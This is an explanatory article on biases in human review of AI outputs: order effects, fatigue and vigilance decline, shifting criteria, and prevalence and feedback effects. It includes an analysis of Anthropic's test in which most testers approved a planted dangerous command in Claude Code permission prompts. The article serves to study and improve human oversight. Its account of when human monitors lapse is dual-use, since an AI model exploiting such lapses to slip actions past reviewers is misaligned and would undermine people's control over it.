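Shokouhi and colleagues found that rating one item can make assessors more or less likely to repeat that rating on the next item, depending on what the first rating was. They asked professional assessors to rate web pages as Bad, Good or Perfect matches for 400 queries from the Bing search engine. Some assessors rated only the target page, while others first rated another page for the same query. Those who had just rated a page Good or Perfect most often gave the target page the same rating. Those who had just rated a page Bad were *less* likely to rate the target page Bad than assessors who saw it alone.

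A run of items can have a different effect from a single one. In an earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues, assessors who began with many highly relevant documents rated later ones lower, and those who began with poor documents rated later ones higher. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language models used as judges, calls this threshold priming, because the early documents set a threshold for the later ones. Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible because one page hardly changes an assessor's idea of how good the results generally are, while a long run does. A reviewer who starts the day with a strong model's outputs might likewise be stricter with a weak model's outputs afterwards.

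Earlier items can also change what people notice. Newell and Ruths (2016), in *How One Microtask Affects Another*, asked online workers to give five labels to each of ten images. The first five images showed food for one group and other cultural subjects, such as dance and sport, for another. The last five were the same for everyone and showed meals from different countries. A simple program could identify a worker's group from their labels for these last five images about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

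Newell and Ruths report a distance of at least 51% between the two groups' labels, where 0% means identical distributions and 100% means no overlap. A second experiment compared food with kitchen objects and gave at least 31%. The distance there was 28% on the first shared image and still 12% on the fifth. In the first experiment, workers who began with food used the word "food" less often afterwards and chose more specific words such as "spicy" and "sauce". Workers were describing images freely, so the results don't measure an effect on yes-or-no labels. But a reviewer who has just seen several invented citations may well look harder for another and pay less attention to tone.

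*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged a batch of 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Both trends were highly significant in a test that seems to treat all 44,550 labels as independent. The evidence for an order effect is weaker than that test implies, because there were only 3,000 tweets and each kept the same position for all of its annotators. If the tweets near the start of the batches happened to be slightly more offensive, that alone would produce part of the trend. The researchers acknowledge that the order may not have been random enough. They also can't separate the influence of earlier tweets from boredom or fatigue, which they think is a likely cause.

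### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Experienced professionals also reverse themselves from one case to the next. Chen and colleagues studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In each setting, either the quality of one case should not predict the quality of the next, or the researchers could measure that quality. Courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival. The loan officers reviewed shuffled applications in an experiment in India. For the umpires, cameras recorded exactly where each pitch went. Chicago Booth Review's *How a widespread fallacy causes bad decisions* gives some of the figures for the judges and loan officers.

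| Decision | Effect of the previous decision | When the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum | 0.5 points less likely after a grant, and up to 3.3 points in some groups of cases | After two grants in a row (5.5 points) |
| Approving a loan | 22.8 points less likely after an approval when pay was flat | Without strong rewards for accuracy |
| Calling a strike | 1.5 points less likely after a strike | When the pitch was near the edge of the strike zone (more than double) |

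These differences can be converted into a share of changed decisions. Let $a$ be the overall approval rate and $\delta$ the drop in the chance of approval after an approval instead of a rejection. Compared with the average, the chance is lower by $\delta(1-a)$ after an approval and higher by $\delta a$ after a rejection. Since approvals make up a share $a$ of the previous decisions, the average change is

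$$a\,\delta(1-a) + (1-a)\,\delta a = 2\delta a(1-a)$$

By this formula, order alone reversed up to 2% of asylum decisions and up to 9% of loan decisions. In the invented case, where $\delta$ is 7.5 points and $a$ is one half, order would reverse about 3.7% of judgments on borderline outputs.

Chen and colleagues think the main cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is unlikely to continue even when each outcome is independent. Someone who believes this expects a bad case after a good one, and that expectation can settle a close decision. Contrast with the previous case would produce the same pattern. For judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no difference once the researchers accounted for the previous decision, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But they measured quality imperfectly and couldn't rule out contrast.

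The evidence against some other explanations was better. Umpires' reversals were just as strong after obvious, correct calls, which suggests that they weren't compensating a team for a doubtful call. Judges' most recent decision had an effect of its own, whereas under a private quota for approvals only the number of recent approvals should matter.

### When people repeat and when they reverse

Attraction is common in quick judgments of faint or brief stimuli and in ratings on a scale, while reversal is common when people make considered yes-or-no decisions and expect a mixture of both answers. Asylum judges with moderate grant rates showed more reversal than those who granted or refused nearly every claim, perhaps because a streak doesn't surprise someone who expects the same answer almost every time. Reversal was also stronger when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time,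 and weaker among more experienced people.

The form of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because the circle and patch experiments also had two possible answers and found attraction. People in those experiments saw the evidence for a fraction of a second, so they may have relied on their last decision. They also had less reason to think about how often each answer should occur.

A reviewer who checks AI answers one by one resembles a loan officer more than someone watching flashes on a screen, so reversal seems more likely when faults are reasonably common. A user clicking through permission prompts decides quickly and expects to approve, so they might be more prone to repetition. Both predictions are uncertain because the studies differ in many ways at once, and Benwell and colleagues found people who repeated and people who alternated in the same experiment. A developer would therefore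 have to estimate $h$ separately for each reviewer. Measuring a coefficient of 0.15 with a 95% interval of ±0.10 would require each reviewer to judge roughly 1,500 borderline outputs.

### Why the order of the items matters

A sequence effect does less damage to a set of labels if the preceding item is unrelated to the current one. Suppose that many reviewers with $h = +0.15$ judge the same borderline output, each seeing the items in a different random order. If half of them have just rejected an item and half have just approved one, about 54% of one group and about 46% of the other reject the output. The average is 50%, as it would be without the effect.

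If reviewers reject only 10% of outputs, the average chance of rejection for a borderline output is $0.1 \times 53.7\% + 0.9 \times 46.3\%$, or 47%. Random order doesn't remove the effect in this case, but it gives every equally borderline output the same 47% chance. The reviewers become slightly more lenient without favouring one output over another.

Adding reviewers does not remove this effect if they all see the outputs in the same order. If every reviewer sees the borderline output right after an obviously faulty one, about 54% will reject it, while about 46% will reject an equally good output that always follows an obviously sound one. This is why the gap in the translation scores fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when Mathur and colleagues averaged 15 workers instead of using one. They note that a person could raise a system's score by always placing its translations after good ones.

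Shuffling the items once and then keeping that order is still good enough for some purposes. Each translation system's outputs follow good and bad translations about equally often, so its average score over many outputs is fair even though the scores of single translations are not. The same applies when each output receives only one label. A reward model learns from many similar outputs, and the errors in their labels largely cancel out if the preceding items were unrelated to what those outputs have in common.

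The effects of earlier items don't cancel out if a program chooses the order. In active learning, a program uses the labels collected so far to decide which item a person should label next. Beck and colleagues mention active learning as a common reason why items don't appear in random order. Suppose the program treats a certain phrase as a possible sign of a fault, and shows outputs containing it right after outputs that reviewers have rejected. Of 1,000 borderline outputs with the phrase, reviewers with $h = +0.15$ reject about 537. Of 1,000 equally good outputs without it, shown after approvals, they reject about 463. With 100 outputs of each kind, a gap of 7.5 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is more than three times its standard error, so collecting more labels makes a false pattern look better established. If the reviewers tended to reverse their answers, the phrase would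 wrongly appear to be a sign of quality.

Logs of a coding agent's permission prompts are poor evidence of whether a user's last answer affects the next one, because the order of the prompts depends on the work. A command that changes a database may usually follow a harmless request to read a file, which the user has just approved. If users approve 97% of prompts, only about 3% of prompts follow a rejection, and the agent has probably changed its plan in response. It then proposes different actions from those it proposes after an approval, so a difference in approval rates could come from the actions rather than the user's last answer.

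## Fatigue and long review sessions

Reviewers' judgments can also change gradually over a session, regardless of the last few items they saw. In monitoring tasks, people detect fewer targets as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the research uses simple displays, such as flashes that are occasionally a little brighter, so it may not apply to people reading AI output. The most direct evidence on AI output comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which people caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions got longer.

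### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he designed. For two hours, observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detections fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

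Mackworth published the results in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) says he also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the fall in vigilance, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. In overload theories, monitoring uses up limited mental resources, while in underload theories it is so monotonous that the mind wanders. In the opportunity-cost model, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, which seems to fit a programmer who wants to get back to work. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence.

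### Three explanations for missed faults

Suppose Reviewer A normally rejects 60% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones, but after three hours rejects only 40% of faulty outputs. The share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects at that point can help explain the drop.

A may have lost sensitivity, so that faulty outputs look more like sound ones. If $c$ stayed at +0.70, A's d′ must have fallen from 1.90 to 0.89, and false rejections must have risen from 5% to 13%. If A's cut-off instead stayed at the same distance from the peak for sound outputs, false rejections would have remained at 5%.

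A may have become more lenient. Psychologists call this a "conservative" shift because the observer is more reluctant to report a signal. With d′ still at 1.90, $c$ rises to 1.20 and false rejections fall to 1.6%.

A's attention may also have lapsed. If A approves a third of all outputs without considering them, both rejection rates fall by a third, and false rejections drop to 3.3%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.58 and a $c$ of 1.04, as if A had become both less sensitive and more lenient.

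All of these changes can happen together. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model in which people either attend to an item or guess. In the notation of signal detection theory, a model of this kind gives

$$H = (1-\ell)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) + \ell g, \qquad F = (1-\ell)\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) + \ell g$$

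Here $\ell$ is the share of items on which the reviewer's attention lapses, and $g$ is the chance that the reviewer rejects such an item anyway. A developer can measure only $H$ and $F$, so, as Gyles and colleagues point out, yes-or-no answers alone can't separate the model's four unknowns.

### Why near-zero false rejections hide the cause

In classic vigilance experiments, people hardly ever report a signal that isn't there. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that this makes a criterion shift look like a loss of sensitivity, because a false-alarm rate near zero can barely fall.

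For example, suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of faulty outputs and 0.1% of sound ones, then becomes more lenient and rejects only 40% of the faulty ones, while their real d′ stays the same. The share of sound outputs they reject falls to about 0.02%. In a sample of 500 sound outputs, the expected number of false rejections drops from 0.5 to 0.1, so the developer will probably see none in either period. With the usual correction of adding half a judgment to each cell, the calculated d′ falls from about 3.3 to 2.8.

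In 2016, the psychologists Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many reported losses of sensitivity were artefacts of this kind. In their experiment, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, people had to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers counted every word, both sensitivity and criterion seemed to change. When they counted only the targets and these similar words, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not fall.

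Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this kind of experiment is unsuitable for measuring either change. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and they think it would be wrong to reject altogether the idea that sensitivity falls. But they accept that very low false-alarm rates and lapses can each make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't.

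### Which explanation the experiments favour

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when one pair attributed it to the criterion and another pair found a fall in sensitivity (d′). By the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman had concluded that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A reviewer who checks answers against a memorised policy meets the second condition but usually not the first, since Parasuraman's fast tasks presented an item at least every 2.5 seconds or so. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Klein and Feltmate recommend repeating this kind of analysis with methods that don't show a loss of sensitivity where there is none.

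One such method is to vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. A more lenient criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signals.

McCarley and Yamani (2021, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*) tested 356 people at 40 items a minute, a pace meant to make losses of sensitivity more likely. Participants became more lenient and lapsed more often, but the study found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize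 the vigilance decrement*) reached a similar conclusion.

Not all recent results agree. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that d′ fell sharply over 18 minutes when people received no feedback, and less when they did. Lapses could explain some of that fall, because they lower the calculated d′. On balance, the newer evidence favours leniency and lapses as explanations, at least for simple displays.

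Gyles and colleagues tested a task that depends on judgment more than eyesight. They told 180 people to imagine monitoring a network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and pressed a key if the numbers seemed too high overall. Between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%. But participants got better at judging the numbers, and neither hits nor false alarms clearly changed. A more realistic task may produce a much smaller decline in performance, although 12 minutes is short compared with a rater's working day.

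### Reviewers who set their own pace

People watching Mackworth's clock had only a moment to notice each signal, but AI reviewers can usually look at an output for as long as they like. So can doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays). *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts in England on mammograms from more than a million women. Recalling a woman for further tests corresponds to rejecting an output.

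The experts found as many cancers late in a session as early on, even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time they spent per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They had apparently become more lenient, but their overall accuracy improved because the women they no longer recalled very rarely had cancer.

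Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether recalls fell later in a session because the cases or the experts were different. In part of the data, a second expert had read the same cases in reverse order, and recalls still fell over that expert's session. They also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so the decline wasn't caused by faster or more lenient experts working longer.

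An earlier study in Norway found that the number of cancers detected fell slightly, by about 5%, over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The same kind of criterion shift could explain both studies' results if the Norwegian radiologists started from a point on the ROC curve where flagging fewer cases means missing more cancers. Neither study supports a simple rule that long sessions make experts worse. But these radiologists were highly trained and had strong reasons to care about each case, which may not be true of a paid rater or a hurried programmer.

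There is less evidence about people who label text. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators worked through several batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the annotators. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where very long runs became more common. The researchers interpret the long runs as a sign that annotators were on "autopilot".

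A change in the texts could also lengthen the runs of the same label. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 items. If one label applied to 60% of texts and the other two to 20% each, the average would be 1.8, even for a perfectly attentive annotator.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic tested human approval before making its classifier the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

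Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, with a sampling error of about ±2 percentage points. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Later commands were probably no harder to recognise, since the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well at every session length.

Anthropic doesn't say how many testers the 17% and 5% rates are based on. But even if only 100 testers had already answered 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the later rate would be about 2% to 11%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

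### What the drop from 17% to 5% could mean

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands either, so d′ and $c$ can only be estimated. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, their overall d′ was about 0.8 and their $c$ about 1.5. Those values would mean that the testers were both lenient and poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. At that d′, they would have had to reject about 22% of the safe commands to catch half of the dangerous ones.

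These estimates depend heavily on the assumed false-rejection rate. At 1%, d′ would be about 1.2, and at 10% it would be only 0.2.

The same problem affects the drop over the session. Starting from 17% hits and 3% false rejections, each of the three explanations can account for the whole fall to 5% hits:

| What changed | Late false rejections | Calculated d′, early to late | Calculated $c$, early to late |
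|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity fell | 3% | 0.93 to 0.24 | 1.42 to 1.76 |
| Criterion became more lenient | 0.5% | 0.93 to 0.93 | 1.42 to 2.11 |
| Lapses became more common | 0.9% | 0.93 to 0.73 | 1.42 to 2.01 |

In the first row, the testers' cut-off stays at the same distance from the peak for safe commands. The calculated $c$ still rises, because its zero point moves when the two peaks come closer together. In the last row, if testers read all of the early prompts, they approve 71% of the later ones without reading them.

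The missing number is how often the testers reject safe commands late in a session. It would be easy to obtain, and the vendor may already have the answers in its logs. Out of 1,000 such commands, the testers would reject about 30 if only their sensitivity had changed, 5 if only their criterion had, and 9 if only their lapse rate had. Reliably distinguishing a change in criterion from a change in lapse rate would take several thousand commands.

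Lapses seem especially plausible here because the command was clearly dangerous. If everyone who read it had rejected it, the hit rates of 17% early on and 5% later would equal the share of testers who were reading. A low d′ would then reflect how testers handled the prompts rather than their ability to recognise danger. Some testers may also have read the command and approved it because nothing of theirs was at risk.

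This is one reason to be cautious about applying the result to real work, where a deleted file might belong to the user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Its figures from real use are consistent with the result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But the classifier was optional at the time, so the two groups may have had different users and tasks.

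The drop over the session might also occur because the early and late groups contain different kinds of testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody was tested both early and late, and people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 5%, however long they work. If hasty testers make up a fifth of the early group and all of the late group, the catch rate will fall from 17% to 5% without any tester getting worse. Anthropic could check this as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did, by comparing only testers whose sessions were equally long.

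### Fatigue, habit and reasonable trust

Fatigue explains only a small part of the poor result, even if it caused the whole drop. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. They would still have missed the other 874, about 96% of the commands they actually missed. Fatigue could explain more only if performance had already collapsed within the first few prompts.

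A user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may press "yes" out of habit as soon as the prompt appears, even when rested. This habit should depend on how many similar prompts the user has seen, whereas fatigue should build up with hours of work and ease after rest.

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. General tiredness can't easily explain such a large gap, because it would make people less careful with both. However, the gap doesn't prove that people approve commands out of habit. Users may have more reasons to reject a plan, such as wanting a different feature, and they may see it before the work begins, when they are fresher.

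Users may also have good reasons to approve quickly. When nearly every command is safe, reading each one carefully may take more time than it saves, and people can become more lenient because faults are rare. The formula for the best cut-off gives a rough idea of when this leniency is reasonable. With a d′ of 0.8 and one dangerous command in every 1,000, the testers' estimated criterion of 1.5 would be best if a false approval did about 310 times as much harm as a false rejection. That criterion is too lenient for a command that would delete a company's database, which does far more harm than that, but not for one that would delete a practice file in a test environment.

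Many users have decided not to answer permission prompts at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Users chose these settings deliberately, perhaps to escape constant interruptions, so the settings aren't lapses of attention.

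Some prompts also contain too little information for even an alert user to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about coding agents and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code. A rested user who sees only that line will still have a low d′. The reports don't show how common either problem is, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

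An experiment could separate these causes by placing test commands at different points in a session. If users do better after a rest, fatigue is probably involved. If they do better when a prompt has an unfamiliar layout, habit is a more likely cause. If they reject more commands when a mistake would affect their own work, their earlier approvals may have been a reasonable response to low stakes. Showing users what a command would do, along with its text, would test whether they lacked information.

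### A proposed audit for distressed raters

Long sessions may also change which answers raters prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress could lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. This stress may come from reading about abuse, violence or self-harm, or from low pay and insecure contracts. Their proposal concerns comparisons between two answers, where a rater's overall harshness largely cancels out but a new preference for comforting answers does not.

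Let $p_0$ be the usual chance that raters prefer the more comforting answer, $f$ the share of judgments made under strain, and $\delta$ the change in that chance caused by the strain. The overall chance is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing one option by 15 percentage points in those judgments, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift. It may not make the estimate much more precise either, because raters who share a workplace may shift together. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

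All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a framework for an audit and have not measured any rater's stress or judgments. Most of the evidence they cite about psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing chatbot answers.

The planned pilot wouldn't study raters either. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of an openly available model and check whether software can reliably measure features such as how early an answer offers validation. Even if the later versions were more comforting, the developer's choice of training data could be the reason.

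The most direct of their five predictions is that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they read more distressing material. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which AI companies and their vendors normally keep private. A company with such records could show raters the same pair of answers before and after a block of distressing prompts. A comparison group would get a neutral block of the same length. If only the first group shifted toward the validating answer, the distressing material would be a more likely cause than session length.

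## Standards that shift over weeks and as models improve

A reviewer's labels can also change over weeks or months, even if the reviewer is rested and sees the items in random order. Sometimes the reviewer looks for the same faults but starts to need more evidence, or less, to reject an output. This is called criterion drift. Someone who checks chatbot answers for false claims might at first reject an answer over one doubtful claim and later let two or three pass. In other cases, the reviewer's idea of what counts as a fault changes. The same person might start rejecting answers for citing no sources, which they used to ignore.

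A developer who scores a reviewer against an old answer key can mistake a change in the reviewer's standard for a change in accuracy or strictness. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 and a $c$ of 0 rejects 83% of faulty outputs and 17% of sound ones, and then adopts a new rule about sources. Of 100 outputs that the key lists as sound, 20 break the new rule. The reviewer now rejects 83% of those 20 and 17% of the other 80, or about 30% of the outputs that the key lists as sound. The calculated d′ falls to about 1.47 and $c$ to −0.22, so the reviewer appears less accurate and stricter, even though they are as accurate by the new standard as they were by the old one.

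### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people revising their standards as they graded in *Who Validates the Validators?* Nine practitioners who use language models at work tried a tool that builds automatic checks for a model's outputs. In the example task, the model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria, many of which the tool suggested, and gave individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool then searched for checks that agreed with those votes.

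Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether the model could extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike by dropping the symbol, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

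Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They argue that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria, so nobody can settle the criteria completely in advance. Even the two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria kept refining those criteria afterwards.

The proper-noun example shows that a change of threshold and a change of standard can look the same in the labels. Moving from "all" to "most" loosens the cut-off on the same scale, but these participants had thought about the rule and preferred the new version. A tired reviewer who unknowingly becomes more lenient could produce the same votes. Consistent votes can also be misleading. One participant twice gave an output a thumbs-down only to match earlier votes, without believing the output was bad.

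The study is good evidence that criteria can change within an hour, but it doesn't show how many votes changed or what happens over weeks. Its participants were also free to set their own criteria. A paid rater with detailed guidelines has less freedom, though the guidelines may not cover a new kind of fault. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding and describes Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them first.

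In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and was the same in both rounds, and participants didn't know it would be repeated.

Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual ratings varied much more. Zhang and colleagues estimate a typical measurement error of 1.6 points, so one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of mind. If researchers approved every idea they rated 6 or higher, an idea with a true rating of 7 would get the same verdict twice only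 about 61% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in the estimated weights that the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities. This suggests that the researchers' standard stayed much the same, although a study of this size could miss modest changes.

The team also used the repeated idea to check whether an apparent improvement was real. Before the second round, they tuned an AI evaluator to the first round's ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but 0.16 points lower after the team subtracted each person's change in rating on the repeated idea. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared once they allowed for drift. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes gains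 larger than the original 0.29. Each correction also relied on two noisy ratings of a single idea.

A person's judgment can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels. The study had only one reader, so it can't show how common this pattern is. A reviewer of AI answers might similarly notice the same odd sentence in March and in June, but call it a fault only in June.

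### Two opposite effects of rare faults

Better models make fewer mistakes, and psychologists have found that rarer mistakes can make reviewers either stricter or more lenient.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Much of the evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a gun in an X-ray of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates in such experiments have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. People mainly become more lenient about what they let through. They may also stop searching sooner, as a reviewer might skim a long answer after many faultless ones.

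Some of this leniency is reasonable, because the best cut-off is more lenient when faults are rare, but it is still a problem for a developer who wants "approved" to mean the same thing throughout.

As clear examples of a category become rare, people expand the category to include milder ones, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became less common for one group. That group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while a group with a constant share of blue dots did not.

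The effect appeared even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

One of Levari and colleagues' seven experiments closely resembles reviewing AI output. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposals for scientific studies. In one of two conditions, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96, and participants then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. Participants who saw a constant mixture of proposals did not show this increase.

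If proposals fall on a single scale from ethical to unethical, a reviewer who broadens the category "unethical" is becoming stricter, which moves their cut-off away from the most accurate one. But no fixed fact determines whether an ambiguous proposal is unethical, so the extra rejections aren't necessarily errors. They do show that the verdict on a proposal can depend on the other proposals in the queue.

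### Feedback about mistakes

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback reversed how people's standards shifted when blue dots became rare. The 51 people analysed judged 200 dots, half of them from the blue end of the range, and then 400 dots, only 10% of them from that end. Each person did this once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue became rare, people became less likely to call a given dot blue if they got feedback and more likely if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) hardly changed in either case.

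The researchers suggest that people watch different things with and without feedback. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 and a $c$ of 0. When half of the outputs are faulty, this reviewer rejects half of them, and false rejections make up half of the errors. When only 10% are faulty, the reviewer, using the same criterion, rejects 24%, and false rejections make up 90% of the errors. A reviewer who learns about each error will see that nearly all of them are false rejections, and may become more lenient. Without feedback, the reviewer will notice only that rejections have become about half as common, and may become stricter to compensate.

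*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions. In a labelling app, 803 people, from novices to doctors, judged whether each lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, 50% or 20% of them melanomas, and gave feedback on either every answer or none. With feedback, people were clearly more lenient when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, the average $c$ moved slightly the other way, from 0.34 to 0.31, a change easily explained by chance.

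People were also more lenient in the block after a feedback block with few melanomas and stricter after one with many, whether or not the later block gave feedback. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block. The carry-over was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it was still present when Wolfe looked only at blocks more than two hours apart. He found no sign that it faded over the study's six days, but 84% of the pairs of blocks were less than a day apart, so there is less evidence about longer delays.

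If the same happens with text, the examples in a rater's training could affect months of later labels. Raters who train with feedback on a set where half the examples are faulty might start out stricter than raters whose training set had few faults. Two groups hired at different times would then use different thresholds even with identical guidelines.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) report in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that experience reduces the effect of feedback but doesn't remove it. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. The analysis covered 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. When given feedback, both groups' criteria for identifying blast cells became more lenient as the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%, but the professionals' criterion shifted less. Without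 feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

The order of the conditions mattered here too. Novices who began without feedback had a $c$ close to 0. Those who had just finished the feedback condition, which ended with rare blast cells, started the condition without feedback with a $c$ of 0.89 and stayed lenient, although half of the cells were now blast cells. The professionals had a $c$ of 0.37 even when they began without feedback, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

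Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a condition with 1–30% targets and one with 40–60%. People were much more lenient when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change consistently. Feedback after every item increased the shift by about 0.97. A summary at the end of each block made no reliable difference, but all six of those estimates came from one publication. The shift also grew by about 0.54 for every ten percentage points of difference in prevalence, so a reviewer's threshold might move gradually if a model improves gradually.

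The average may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals are more likely to publish striking results, though differences between the experiments could also explain it. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

These studies agree about what happens when people receive feedback on every item, but not about what happens when they don't:

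| Study | Task | With feedback, as targets become rare | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
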